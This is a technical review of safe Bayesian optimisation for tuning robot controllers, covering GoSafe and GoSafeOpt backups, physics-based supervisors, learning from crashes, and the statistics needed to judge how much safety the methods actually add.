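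### How GoSafe and GoSafeOpt use a backup

SafeOpt chooses gains before an experiment and then waits for the result. But a robot takes some time to become unsafe, and a computer monitoring it can change the gains before that happens. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) used this delay to test gains that SafeOpt would not certify.

GoSafe keeps a safe set of pairs, each consisting of some gains and a state of the robot from which those gains are safe. It builds and uses this set in three stages:

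1. It runs ordinary SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. It starts the robot in other states and learns which certified gains would keep it safe from there.
3. It tries uncertified gains and compares the robot's state with the border of the safe set throughout the experiment. If the state reaches the border, the algorithm switches to gains that the safe set lists for that state.

If the robot finishes an experiment in the third stage without switching to a backup, the algorithm adds the new gains to the safe set and goes back to SafeOpt to explore around them. This lets it cross the gaps that stop SafeOpt. If the robot had to switch, the algorithm records the gains as interrupted. They may have been harmless, so the algorithm can try them again once it knows backups for more states.

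In the second stage, the algorithm has to explore every combination of position and speed that might matter. According to Sukhija and colleagues, this becomes difficult with more than three state variables, and their arm had six. GoSafeOpt therefore drops this stage and collects backups as a by-product of certified experiments. If a set of gains kept the arm safe through a whole experiment, those gains were also safe from every state the arm passed through, so the algorithm stores each of those states with the gains.

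While it tests uncertified gains, GoSafeOpt looks at each new state x for a stored pair (a_s, x_s) that satisfies

l(a_s) ≥ L_x · ( ‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ )

for every constraint. Here l(a_s) is the lower bound on the safety value of the stored gains, L_x limits how fast that safety value can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. If no stored pair qualifies, the algorithm switches to the stored gains with the largest remaining safety value, l(a_s) − L_x‖x − x_s‖.

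As an invented example, suppose that some stored gains keep the arm at least 10 cm from its limit, L_x is 2 and the arm can move 1 cm between measurements. The test may continue as long as the arm is within 4 cm of one of the stored states, because 10 = 2 × (4 + 1). If the next measurement shows the arm 5 cm away, the condition fails and the backup takes over. The remaining safety value is 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, which is just enough. The formula includes Ξ to account for movement between measurements, so that the backup always takes over in time.

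### What the backup theorems assume

Both papers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every constraint holds at every moment of every experiment, including those with uncertified gains. The proofs keep SafeOpt's assumptions about the seed, the noise and the norm bound, and also require the Lipschitz constants.

GoSafeOpt's theorem also assumes that the computer measures the state at fixed intervals and that people know Ξ, a bound on how far the state can move between measurements. Sukhija and colleagues admit that Ξ can be hard to estimate, and suggest finding a cautious value through controlled experiments, perhaps with the initial safe controller. This could underestimate Ξ, since a gentle controller may never move the robot as fast as an aggressive one. GoSafe's theorem instead assumes continuous monitoring. For real computers, Baumann and colleagues have the algorithm switch to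 a backup controller at a set distance before the border, and say that people must choose this distance to suit the robot's dynamics and the measurement rate.

The measured state must also include everything that determines what the robot does next under given gains. If a motor overheats during a risky test and nobody measures its temperature, gains that were safe earlier from the same position and speed may no longer be safe.

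GoSafeOpt's theorem covers only constraints on the worst moment of an experiment, such as the smallest distance to a wall. It doesn't cover limits on a total, such as energy use, because the robot could stay under the limit both before and after switching to a backup controller and still exceed it overall.

Under these assumptions, the backup's safety follows from earlier experiments and doesn't have to be assumed separately. The algorithm has already tried the backup gains on the robot, so it depends less on the kernel to judge them than it would for untested gains, but it now depends on L_x. To supply L_x, an engineer would have to know how much the rest of an experiment could change if the arm began that part a centimetre away, which may be no easier than supplying B.

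The researchers who built these robots did not calculate such values. Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that balances a pole. They set β to 3, the value that Fiedler and colleagues list, but their formula uses the square root of β, so the multiplier was about 1.7. They limited both angles to 90 degrees and switched to the backup controller whenever the lower bound at the current state fell below 1. If that bound is in radians, the backup took over unless the bound guaranteed that both angles would stay within about 33 degrees of the centre. This wide margin may have contributed as much to safety as the confidence intervals did. Most tests in the third stage ended with a switch to the backup, and the pole never fell.

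Sukhija and colleagues used a multiplier of 3 on the Franka arm. Fiedler and colleagues list 4 for GoSafeOpt, which matches one of its simulations. Sukhija and colleagues also replaced the switching condition above with a quicker one, which lets a test continue while the arm is within a fixed distance of a stored state with a high enough safety value. They say it is possible to derive distances that preserve the guarantee, but for the arm they took ranges from a simulator and fine-tuned the values in careful hardware experiments. The rule should allow more distance from states with higher safety values, but the published thresholds do the opposite as printed, possibly because two labels were swapped. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

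Neither algorithm monitors certified tests for danger, because the theorem implies that they are already safe. In one of the simulations by Sukhija and colleagues, about four of GoSafeOpt's 4,000 tests (0.1 per cent) were unsafe. All of them happened during certified exploration, when no backup was ready to take over. The uncertified tests had a backup, and none of them was unsafe. A laboratory that doubts its β could leave the backup active in every test, though this would interrupt some tests needlessly.

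Some newer methods still rely on a backup. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning algorithms, SOOPER and SAILR, that treat a call to the backup as the end of the episode. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid needing the backup, whereas GoSafeOpt only records which gains needed it.

### A supervisor computed from physics

GoSafe has to learn its backups from experiments. Engineers who have a physics model of the robot can compute one before the robot moves. Akametalu and co-authors published a method for this in 2014, and Fisac and colleagues combined it with related work in their 2017 paper. They write the robot's motion as

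ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state, u is the command and d is a disturbance that stands for everything missing from the model. They assume that d lies within known bounds and treat the problem as a game, in which the controller tries to avoid a crash and the disturbance tries to cause one. This is called reachability analysis. Its solution gives a value V(x) for each state and the best command to give there. If V(x) is positive, the robot can still avoid every failure, however the disturbance behaves within its bounds.

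The supervisor doesn't restrict the learning algorithm while V(x) is above zero, and takes over when V(x) reaches zero. For a falling drone, this boundary depends on both height and speed. In a hypothetical example, if full thrust could slow a drone by 5 m/s² and the disturbance could reduce that by 1.5 m/s², the drone would need 0.14 metres to stop from a descent of 1 m/s and 0.57 metres from 2 m/s, so the supervisor would have to apply full thrust at those heights.

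Fisac and colleagues tested how far a supervisor could replace a good starting controller. They set all the gains of a learning controller to zero and started a quadrotor in mid-air, so it immediately went into free fall. Near the floor the supervisor commanded full thrust, and the drone stopped and hovered just above the ground. The supervisor had to keep stepping in at first, which slowed learning because the algorithm could not observe the effects of the commands that were overridden. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed the intended path.

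In this experiment, the supervisor kept the drone from ever hitting the ground, without help from a safe seed or a GP (the paper's GP was switched off). The supervisor's model relied on a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² that people had chosen. As in the early SafeOpt work, a separate on-board controller kept the drone stable sideways, and motion capture measured its position.

### When the supervisor's model is wrong

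A wide disturbance bound makes the supervisor intervene early and often. To narrow it, Fisac and colleagues trained a GP on the difference between the drone's actual acceleration and the model's prediction, and used the GP's 95 per cent interval at each state as the new bound. This interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, almost the same as the hand-picked 2 in the SafeOpt experiments, and it too applies to one state at a time.

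They therefore added a check. As new measurements come in, the computer recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound, and the supervisor takes over if this probability gets too low. The probability starts at 95 per cent. If new data leave the uncertainty unchanged but move the predicted disturbance, it falls to 83 per cent for a move of one standard deviation and 48 per cent for a move of two.

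In their second experiment, the drone needed the check almost at once. It started with the ±1.5 m/s² bound, flew for 10 seconds and fitted a GP to the data, which gave a safe set that was too large. Soon after the computer began using this set, the drone measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the supervisor repeatedly kept it from descending. A second GP, fitted to 20 seconds of data, gave a smaller safe set, and the drone could follow its path again without further interventions of this kind. The computer had re-estimated the kernel's parameters from each batch of data, so this seems to be a hardware example of the danger that safe-optimisation researchers try to avoid by fixing those parameters.

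The third experiment compared flights with and without the check. A lighter quadrotor followed a gentle up-and-down path, with a hand-set disturbance bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, aimed at the drone. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the supervisor was still working. With it, the supervisor detected the mismatch, took over and kept the drone out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

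*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, attributes this difference to online learning. More precisely, both drones were learning to fly, but only one also used new data to check the supervisor's model.

The comparison is good evidence that a computed supervisor can fail when its model is wrong, and that this check helped. But the setup favored the check in one respect, because the researchers had angled the fan so that its effect grew as the drone descended. This gave the computer some warning while the drone still had time to climb. A sudden gust just above the floor might have given no warning. A stronger version of the check would bound the probability of staying safe indefinitely, but it takes too long to compute during flight, so the drone used a version that gives only a local guarantee about the direction in which safety changes at the current state.

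### Stops, nets and people

An emergency stop prevents harm only if it acts early enough and the robot is safe without power. An arm with brakes may freeze in place, but a drone in mid-air falls. If somebody presses the button after the drone has hit the floor, the stop may prevent further damage, but the violation has already happened. If nobody presses it, the stop did not directly prevent any damage, although having it available may have encouraged the researchers to choose looser limits.

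An automatic stop can also cause a crash. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) taught a small four-legged robot called Solo to jump. High jumps need a lot of current, and if the motors draw too much, the voltage drops and the control boards go into a safe mode that shuts down all the motors. This may protect the electronics, but the robot then lands badly and crashes.

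Fisac and colleagues list earlier demonstrations that relied on people or their surroundings for safety. A trained pilot could take over an autonomous helicopter at any time, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and a quadrotor flew aerobatics inside a safety net. They consider these measures mostly effective but warn that handovers to a pilot are notorious for causing accidents.

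These protections act in different ways, and a violation count can mislead if a paper doesn't report them. The empty track makes a loss of control harmless but no less likely. The pilot may prevent a loss of control, and the flight is then recorded as safe even if the algorithm chose gains that would have crashed the helicopter. To judge the algorithm, readers need to know how often someone stepped in.

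### Learning from failed experiments

If a laboratory can tolerate some failures, it can learn from them. The simplest way is to give every failed setting a fixed bad score, but Marco and colleagues point out that choosing that score usually takes expert knowledge. They instead leave the score undefined for a failed test and record only that the test failed.

For Solo, the constraint g(a) is the sum of the peak currents in its eight motors. A jump succeeds if g(a) is at most some threshold c, which nobody knows beforehand. A successful jump gives a measurement of the current, as in an ordinary GP. A failed jump gives no measurement, but it shows that g(a) was above c. The researchers adapted the GP so that it can use both kinds of information, and it estimates c along with the kernel parameters. For an untried setting, it then gives

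Pr(success) = Φ( (c − μ)/s )

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The algorithm multiplies this by the improvement it expects from the setting, and tests the setting with the highest product.

Suppose the threshold is 112 amperes and the model predicts 100 for a new setting, with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of success is about 88 per cent, and the algorithm may well try the setting if the predicted jump is high. SafeOpt with β = 2 would exclude it, because the upper end of its interval is 120. Crash constraints therefore make failures less frequent but aren't designed to rule them out.

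On the robot, the algorithm tuned four gains in 50 jumps, 10 of which failed. The best jump reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after extensive tuning by hand. It came on the 26th attempt, from gains close to those that made the robot crash. A more cautious search might never have tried those gains. It is hard to say whether 13 extra centimetres justify 10 crashes, but they may for a light robot that can get up and jump again.

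In one of the paper's simulations, where half of all settings were unsafe, the crash-constraint algorithm was safe in 79 per cent of its tests. SafeOpt was safe in every test, but it never left the safe region in which it started. SafeOpt was also given the true threshold, which the crash-constraint algorithm had to learn.

Marco and colleagues suggest using the learned threshold, 112.34 amperes, in later safety mechanisms for the robot, but a safety limit should be set some margin below it. Failed jumps gave no current readings, so the threshold is an estimate rather than a measured breaking point, and the method forces it to lie above the highest current of any successful jump. In the simulations, where the true threshold was known, the estimates were slightly too high on average. A limit of 107 amperes would still have allowed the best jump, which drew about 104.5 amperes when the researchers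 repeated it ten times.

The idea has since spread to other kinds of search. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) applies it to tuning in which the algorithm receives only comparisons between two experiments and reports of whether one crashed, without any scores.

### What hardware papers report

In the table, "not reported" means that the paper does not mention the item, though the laboratory may still have had it. For instance, Marco and colleagues cite the early quadrotor work as a case in which a robot may need an emergency stop, but the quadrotor researchers do not mention one when describing their set-up.

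| Hardware study | Automatic stop or takeover | Tether, net or other physical protection | People supervising | Interventions and failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and co-authors, quadrotor | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; the authors say the experiments could run without human intervention | One serious crash, after which they stopped the experiment; interventions not reported |
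| Fisac and colleagues, quadrotors | Supervisor computed from a physics model | Not reported | Not reported | Several takeovers and, without the model check, repeated collisions; no totals |
| Baumann and colleagues, Furuta pendulum | Learned backup controller | Not reported | Not reported | Takeovers in most uncertified tests, without a total; the pole never fell |
| Sukhija and colleagues, robot arm | Learned backup controller | Not reported | Not reported | One takeover shown as an example, without a total; no violations in 150 experiments |
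| Marco and colleagues, jumping quadruped | Control boards shut the motors down when the voltage drops | Not reported | Not reported | 10 failed jumps out of 50 |

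## Can the contributions be measured separately?

Researchers can measure what one ingredient adds to a robot's safety by removing it, keeping everything else the same and counting the extra violations. Researchers nearly did this for the angular velocity limit in the early quadrotor work, and Fisac and his co-authors did it for the check on their supervisor's model. SafeOpt's safe-set rule is to test only settings whose lower confidence bound meets the limit. For this rule, the best hardware evidence comes from papers that ran different algorithms on the same robot.

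### Seventeen failures on a pendulum

Baumann and colleagues compared three algorithms on their Furuta pendulum: GoSafe, SafeOpt (which is also GoSafe's first stage) and expected improvement with constraints (EIC). Each algorithm tuned two gains between 0 and 1, one for the angle of the pole and one for the angle of the rotating arm. EIC has no safe set. It favours settings that could improve on the best result so far and gives less weight to those that will probably break a constraint, but it can still test them.

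In one run, EIC failed 10 times and needed 28 tests to find its best gains. In another, it failed 7 times and needed 18 tests. The gains it found were about as good as GoSafe's. If all the failures happened within those tests, 17 of 46 tests failed, or 37 per cent. The pole never fell in several complete runs of GoSafe, each of which began with a SafeOpt stage. That stage lasted 20 tests in the run that the researchers describe in detail. If SafeOpt had also failed in 37 per cent of its tests, 20 successes in a row would happen about once in 10,000 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

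But the researchers changed the kernel as well as the algorithm. They gave GoSafe and SafeOpt a length-scale of 0.01 and EIC one of 0.1, so that EIC would explore faster. By the same reach calculation as for the quadruped, one safe test with the shorter length-scale can certify only gains less than 0.01 further out. SafeOpt's 20 tests therefore cannot have moved either gain by more than about a fifth of its range, whereas EIC could jump anywhere in the range from the start.

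It is hard to say how EIC would have performed with the short length-scale. A failed test gives EIC information mainly about gains within about one length-scale. That region covers 3 per cent of the search area when the length-scale is 0.1, but only 0.03 per cent when it is 0.01. With the short length-scale, EIC would have learned less from each failure and might well have failed more often. SafeOpt with the long length-scale would have taken steps ten times as long, and might have failed too. Baumann and his co-authors report neither combination, and they don't say which gains EIC started from.

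SafeOpt with a cautious kernel was much safer on this pendulum than EIC with a less cautious one, but the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the rule and how much from the kernel. The backup controller did not affect this comparison, because neither SafeOpt nor EIC used it.

The comparison between GoSafe and SafeOpt is better controlled, since both started with the same gains, kernel and confidence multiplier. GoSafe ran more than 100 further tests, found a second safe region and ended with slightly better gains. Neither algorithm dropped the pole. This is evidence that the backup let GoSafe try uncertified gains without a fall, but the number of falls it prevented is unknown. To count them, the researchers would have had to let the interrupted tests continue and risk dropping the pole. Instead, they recorded a reward and a safety value of zero for each one.

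### Clean records on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt on the Franka arm against SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for searches with more parameters. Both algorithms tuned three numbers that scale the stiffness of the manufacturer's controller in three directions. Each number could range from 0 to 1.2, where 1 is the manufacturer's setting, and the search began at 0.6 for all three. Each algorithm had three runs of 50 tests, and neither broke the limit on distance from the wall.

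GoSafeOpt found the better controller. For two of the three directions it chose 1.2, the highest value allowed. The range also extends only 20 per cent beyond a setting that the manufacturer supplies, so much of it may have been harmless. But some of it may have been unsafe, because in at least one test of uncertified gains the arm headed for the wall until the backup took over. The paper reports no search on the real arm without a safe set, so there is no baseline violation rate to compare with zero.

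On the simulated arm, in a path-following task with four parameters, EIC made more than 15 unsafe tests on average in a run of 200, or over 7.5 per cent, while GoSafeOpt made none and reached similar performance. EIC's failure rate on the pendulum was perhaps five times as high. The kernels may explain part of this gap, but the proportion of dangerous settings also differs between robots and between the ranges searched. A rule that keeps the search away from those settings will prevent many violations on one robot and hardly any on another, so no single figure for its contribution applies to all robots.

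Two algorithms that start with the same gains don't necessarily face the same danger. In the arm simulation where GoSafeOpt had a few failures with certified settings, SafeOpt had none. Sukhija and his co-authors say that SafeOpt might have behaved similarly if it had started in the second safe region, which only GoSafeOpt reached. A count of violations alone favours algorithms that explore less, so readers also need to know how far each one explored.

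Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) made a more recent comparison without a Gaussian process in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, keeps SafeOpt's safe seed and safe-set rule but predicts the value at a new setting by averaging nearby measurements, with more weight on closer ones (a Nadaraya-Watson estimator). The safety proof needs a Lipschitz constant L in place of the norm bound. The confidence interval extends at least Lλ on either side of the prediction, where λ is the bandwidth, the distance beyond which measurements are ignored. With their values of L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, that minimum is 0.875, however many tests the robot has done.

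CoLSafe and SafeOpt both ran on a Franka arm with the reward and constraints from the GoSafeOpt work, starting from the manufacturer's controller. CoLSafe improved the reward faster and had no failures. The paper gives no failure count for SafeOpt on the real arm, so the two cannot be compared on safety. Even with that count, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the theory, because the algorithms also differed in the estimator and the kernel settings, as well as in the assumption behind the confidence intervals.

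A clean record without a GP suggests that this arm can be tuned safely without one. It doesn't show whether the safe-set rule was needed, because neither paper reports a run on the real arm without it. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues tested CoLSafe in simulation with two kernels and several bandwidths, changing one thing at a time. This is the right kind of experiment for separating the contributions, but they compared the quality of the resulting controllers, not the number of violations. They also warn that the difference in exploration speed between CoLSafe and SafeOpt depends on the kernels and settings and is hard to generalise.

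The table lists what stayed the same in each hardware comparison.

| Comparison | Starting gains | Prior | Backup or stop | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt and GoSafe, pendulum | Same | Same | Backup for GoSafe only | None for either |
| SafeOpt and EIC, pendulum | Not stated for EIC | Length-scale ten times longer for EIC | No backup for either | None for SafeOpt; 10 and 7 for EIC |
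| GoSafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm, arm | Same | Ranges from a simulator, then fine-tuned on the arm | Backup for GoSafeOpt only | None for either |
| CoLSafe and SafeOpt, arm | Same | Different estimators and settings | None mentioned | None for CoLSafe; no count for SafeOpt |

### Why shares of credit depend on the order

Suppose a laboratory ran all four combinations of kernel and rule on one robot and found the following percentages of runs with at least one violation. The numbers are invented.

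| | Without the safe-set rule | With the safe-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bold kernel (long length-scale) | 40% | 20% |
| Cautious kernel (short length-scale) | 30% | 1% |

The rule and the cautious kernel together reduce the violation rate by 39 percentage points, from 40 per cent to 1. If the laboratory adds the rule first, the rate falls to 20 per cent, so the rule removes 20 points and the kernel 19. If it adds the kernel first, the rate falls to 30 per cent, so the kernel removes 10 points and the rule 29. The rule therefore accounts for 51 per cent of the reduction when added first and 74 per cent when added second. Both figures are correct, and more data would not remove the difference between them.

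The effects of the rule and the kernel partly depend on each other, because the rule uses a confidence bound that depends on the kernel. The rule halves the violation rate with the bold kernel and reduces it by a factor of 30 with the cautious one.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, can still give a single answer. It averages each ingredient's contribution over all the orders in which they can be added, and would credit the rule with 24.5 points and the kernel with 14.5. By convention, it splits equally the 9 points that neither ingredient removes without the other. An engineer usually needs a more practical figure. If she already uses a cautious kernel and is deciding whether to add the rule, that figure is the 29 points the rule would remove.

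The pendulum experiment filled in only two cells of such a table, the bold kernel without the rule and the cautious kernel with it. Those two results are compatible with very different contributions from the kernel and the rule. In the invented example, if the cautious kernel without the rule had led to violations in 2 per cent of runs instead of 30, the kernel alone would have accounted for nearly all of the reduction in violations.

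The starting controller doesn't fit into the table, because SafeOpt can't run without one. A laboratory could only compare better and worse starting controllers, for instance one well inside the limit and one close to it. The share of the safety credited to an emergency stop depends on whether the laboratory counts violations or damage. The table also grows quickly, since five ingredients with two versions each make 32 combinations, and the ingredients can be added in 120 orders.

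### How many clean runs it takes

Many of the published records consist of a small number of tests without a violation. If each independent trial fails with probability p, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 experiments without a violation, as in the first quadrotor task, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 9.5 per cent per experiment. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent again takes 299 experiments without a violation.

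The safety theorem applies to whole runs, so a violation on any flight counts against the run. If each flight had a 9.5 per cent chance of failure, 95 per cent of 30-flight runs would contain at least one violation. One clean run, meaning a run with no violations, is therefore compatible with a procedure that causes a violation in nearly every run. To support the claim that at most 5 per cent of runs contain a violation, a laboratory needs 59 clean runs.

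Counting tests instead of runs doesn't strengthen the evidence. GoSafeOpt's three clean runs on the arm give an upper bound of 63 per cent on the risk per run, and its 150 clean tests give an upper bound of 2 per cent on the risk per test. If the tests are independent, these bounds are equivalent, because a 2 per cent risk per test amounts to a 63 per cent risk over a run of 50 tests.

However, the tests within a run are not independent. SafeOpt chooses each one using the earlier results, and the risk can change as the search moves away from the starting gains. All the tests also depend on the same prior.

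Suppose, as an invented example, that one prior in ten is badly wrong and leads to a violation in half of the tests that use it, while the other nine never lead to one. The average failure rate is then 5 per cent per test. If failures were independent, only 21 per cent of 30-test runs would be clean. But if every test in a run uses the same prior, about 90 per cent are clean. A clean run is therefore weak evidence against a 5 per cent failure rate, and weaker than it would be if failures were independent.

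On hardware, one test can also affect the next. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* added a pause between rounds, but the previous control parameters still had some influence on the next tests. Batteries run down and motors wear as well.

Separate runs are closer to independent if the robot returns to the same condition before each one, but they still share a robot, a task and usually a prior. This is acceptable for checking the theorem's δ, because δ limits the failure probability for each fixed function. However, 59 runs without a failure on one drone are evidence about that drone with those settings.

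Comparisons between algorithms need fewer runs if the difference is large, as it was on the pendulum. The quadcopter researchers had less evidence. They recorded two crashes in 10 rounds with SafeOpt, two in 10 with a variant called SafeOpt∞, and none with their own algorithm, which resets the safe set when it detects a significant change in conditions. They conclude that the reset makes the search safer in practice. That is plausible, but if their algorithm also had 10 rounds and all three were equally likely to crash, there would be an 18 per cent chance that all four crashes happened with the other two.

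The same arithmetic gives a rough number of runs needed to fill in the invented table. At the conventional 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, a laboratory would need about 80 runs of the bold kernel with the rule and about 80 without it to show that 20 per cent is lower than 40. To show that the rule removes more percentage points with the cautious kernel than with the bold one, it would need about 600 runs for each of the four combinations. Small hardware studies may be able to show that an ingredient helps, but they are very unlikely to be able to measure how much its effect depends on another ingredient.

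### A more decisive test

Following Stenger and colleagues' advice on comparing optimisation algorithms would already improve such comparisons. They recommend using the same initial tests and random numbers for every algorithm, putting as much effort into tuning the baselines as the new method gets, repeating the runs, and trying several tasks. They also suggest removing components one at a time to see which matter. For problems with safety limits, they say the number of violations can be informative. Their advice is mainly about ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and their ten-point checklist for reporting results does not mention emergency stops or other interventions.

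To test where the safety comes from, a laboratory would use one robot and one control system, with the same starting gains, search range, confidence multiplier, safety limits and stops in every run. It would test a cautious kernel and a bold one, each with the safe-set rule on and off.

SafeOpt tests some settings only because they could enlarge the safe set, and this reason disappears when the rule is switched off. A fair comparison therefore needs a criterion for choosing settings that works with or without the rule, such as the highest upper confidence bound on performance. The algorithm would apply it only to certified settings with the rule on, and to the whole range with the rule off. The quadruped simulations by Widmer and co-authors, which included an unconstrained search, came fairly close to this comparison.

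The researchers would also have to fix both kernels before the first test, using a simulator or another robot. If they adjust a kernel on the robot itself, as Sukhija and his co-authors did, they should count those tests and any violations in them.

The most informative extra condition would be a search without a safety certificate that takes small steps, testing only settings within a fixed distance of one that had already met the limit. If this search had as few violations as SafeOpt, the confidence bounds would have added little safety beyond that of small steps. Because a search that barely moves will be safe for that reason alone, the laboratory could choose a step size that takes both searches about equally far from the starting gains.

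Existing local optimisers would need some adapting for this. Stenger and colleagues describe TuRBO, which searches a small region that grows when performance improves and shrinks when it doesn't. The size of the region thus responds to performance rather than safety. Their review lists 5 hardware studies of local search, and none of them is among its 16 studies of safe exploration. (They sort papers by problem type, so a study could still have used the other approach as a baseline.)

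Sobol sampling, the review's minimum baseline for any comparison, would also help show how dangerous the range is. It spreads tests evenly over the range without using a model. If 5 per cent of the range is unsafe, about 79 per cent of runs with 30 randomly placed tests would include a violation, and the rate should be similar for evenly spread tests. If the Sobol runs have no violations, the task is too easy to test the safe-set rule, and the laboratory should choose a harder one before spending months on the other conditions.

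Under some of these conditions the robot will exceed its limits, so it has to be able to survive that. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, three people tuned a quadcopter's backflips from the same starting parameters, which came from earlier experiments. Each person ran 15 trials and had two or three crashes. The median trial took 75 seconds with a crash and 25 seconds without, so a crash added only about 50 seconds. With a more expensive robot, the laboratory could set the limits well below the point of damage and count how often the robot exceeds them.

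The robots best suited to this test are sturdy ones, which least need a safety guarantee. A result from a sturdy drone may not carry over to a machine that must not break, whose safety may change more abruptly as its controller gains change. Setting the safety limits far from the point of damage has a similar drawback, because the robot may behave more regularly near those limits than it does close to failure.

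The person holding the stop button should not know which condition is running, since someone who expects trouble will press it sooner. The laboratory should run the conditions in random order, so that a worn motor or a weak battery doesn't affect one of them more than the others. It should record every intervention with the value of the constraint at that moment, and report interventions separately from violations.

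Near misses are also worth counting, and could be defined as tests that come within an agreed distance of the limit without crossing it. They are probably more common than violations, so they would show differences after fewer runs if they do signal danger. But where a controller becomes unstable suddenly, a robot might go from a comfortable margin to a crash with hardly any near misses.

Simulation is the easiest place to start. Stenger and colleagues provide a small benchmark, TuneControl, with 34 variants of a cart that balances a pole and of a system of water tanks. Researchers could realistically do six hundred runs per combination there and map the unsafe settings directly. The results could show whether the rule and the kernel depend on each other strongly enough to justify the hardware time, though they would not give the violation rates of a real robot.

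Testing six conditions on a small drone, with 80 runs per condition and 30 flights per run, would take 14,400 flights. At 25 seconds per flight, that is 100 hours, not counting battery changes and crashes. Stopping each run at its first violation would shorten this, especially in the conditions without the safe-set rule, but the laboratory would learn less about how those searches continue after a failure.

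## What is the theory worth when engineers supply its inputs?

Nobody has yet measured how much safety the theory adds, so engineers have to decide how far to trust a safety certificate that depends on numbers they chose themselves. Researchers disagree about how much trust it deserves, and several groups have tried to replace the norm bound B, the hardest of those numbers to choose, with something an engineer is more likely to know.

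### Three views of a guarantee with guessed inputs

Fiedler and colleagues take the strictest view. For machines where even one violation is unacceptable, they reject any safety claim that depends on a norm bound.

Fiedler and colleagues explain why the known formulas for the norm don't help an engineer much. Some formulas build the norm up from the function's values at finitely many settings. With these, measurements can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, because the function could have a narrow spike between the settings tested. Other formulas split the function into frequencies and give more weight to the high ones. Rapid variation therefore makes the norm large, but an engineer doesn't know how much of it her drone's safety function contains.

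This is a good argument against claiming a guarantee, but it doesn't make every choice of B equally blind. A norm bound limits how much the function can change between two settings. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use this inequality:

|g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ B · √( k(a, a) + k(a′, a′) − 2k(a, a′) )

For the invented drone, the prior standard deviation is 10 and the two nearby pairs of gains have a correlation of 0.9, so the square root is √(100 + 100 − 180), or about 4.5. With B = 2, the safety value can differ by at most 8.9 noise units between the two pairs. If an engineer thinks the fastest rotation could change by more than that, B is too low. Passing this check doesn't show that B is high enough, because a function can satisfy the inequality everywhere and still have a norm above B.

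Berkenkamp and his co-authors are more optimistic. They treat the kernel as real prior knowledge, and in their view an engineer who knows little can choose a cautious kernel and run more experiments. Fiedler and colleagues' simulations support this for errors on the cautious side. When they gave SafeOpt a length-scale a fifth as long as the true one, the search performed worse, but they report no violations for that test. Violations returned when the length-scale was four times too long. An engineer can therefore make up for a poor kernel with more experiments only if it errs on the cautious side, and the less she knows about the robot, the harder it is to tell which side that is.

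Stenger and colleagues accept that constant multipliers often invalidate the guarantee but find the resulting caution useful. Too few hardware runs have been published to say how rare failures are with such multipliers, and the race-car study by Wischnewski and co-authors gives reason for concern. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) apparently refers to that study when it mentions a race car that had violations even though the researchers tuned only one parameter, which should be close to the easiest case.

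The strict and pragmatic views mostly apply to different machines. A constant β may be good enough for a small drone that survives crashes, but the strict view seems right for a car with a person in it.

### What an engineer can learn from a bad result

Even with guessed inputs, the theorem gives an engineer a complete list of possible causes of a failure. If she chose a small δ and the drone still crashes, she should suspect a false premise or a badly chosen constraint before she suspects bad luck.

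She can check them in order. If g stayed above the limit during the crash, the constraint didn't capture the danger, and a more conservative kernel would probably not have helped. If g fell below the limit, she can next compare the measured value with the interval the GP had predicted. Repeated flights with the starting gains will show whether the noise level was too low. Readers can't make even the first check for the quadrotor crash without the flight's score.

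The inequality above also helps to test B. Suppose the invented drone scores 15 with the first pair of gains and −5 with the nearby pair, which SafeOpt had certified with β = 2. The readings differ by 20, and even if noise exaggerated the difference by two noise units in each reading, the true values differ by 16. The norm must then be at least 16/4.5, or about 3.6, so a guess of B = 2 was wrong for this kernel.

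A safe flight can expose the same mistake. If the nearby pair had scored 1, the same calculation would put the norm at 2.2 or more, and the engineer would learn that B = 2 was too low before anything had gone wrong. The check needs no extra flights, so she could run it after every test. It cannot prove that B is high enough, even after a hundred unsurprising flights.

### Could a simple cautious search do as well?

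An engineer might accept all this and still doubt that SafeOpt keeps the robot any safer than a search that takes small steps from gains that have already worked. None of the hardware studies described here compared the two.

The most relevant evidence comes from the simulations of LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), the variant by Fiedler and his co-authors that bases safety on a slope limit L and a hard noise limit E. Its safety rule is essentially a small-step search with a calculated step size. After a measurement y, the robot may try anything within a distance of

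r = (y − E) / L

of the setting it has just tested. With L = 20 per unit of gain and E = 3, a reading of 15 allows a step of 0.6 and a reading of 5 allows only 0.1. A search with a fixed step of 0.3 would be slower than necessary in the first case. In the second it could be dangerous, because the true value might be as low as 2 and could fall by another 6.

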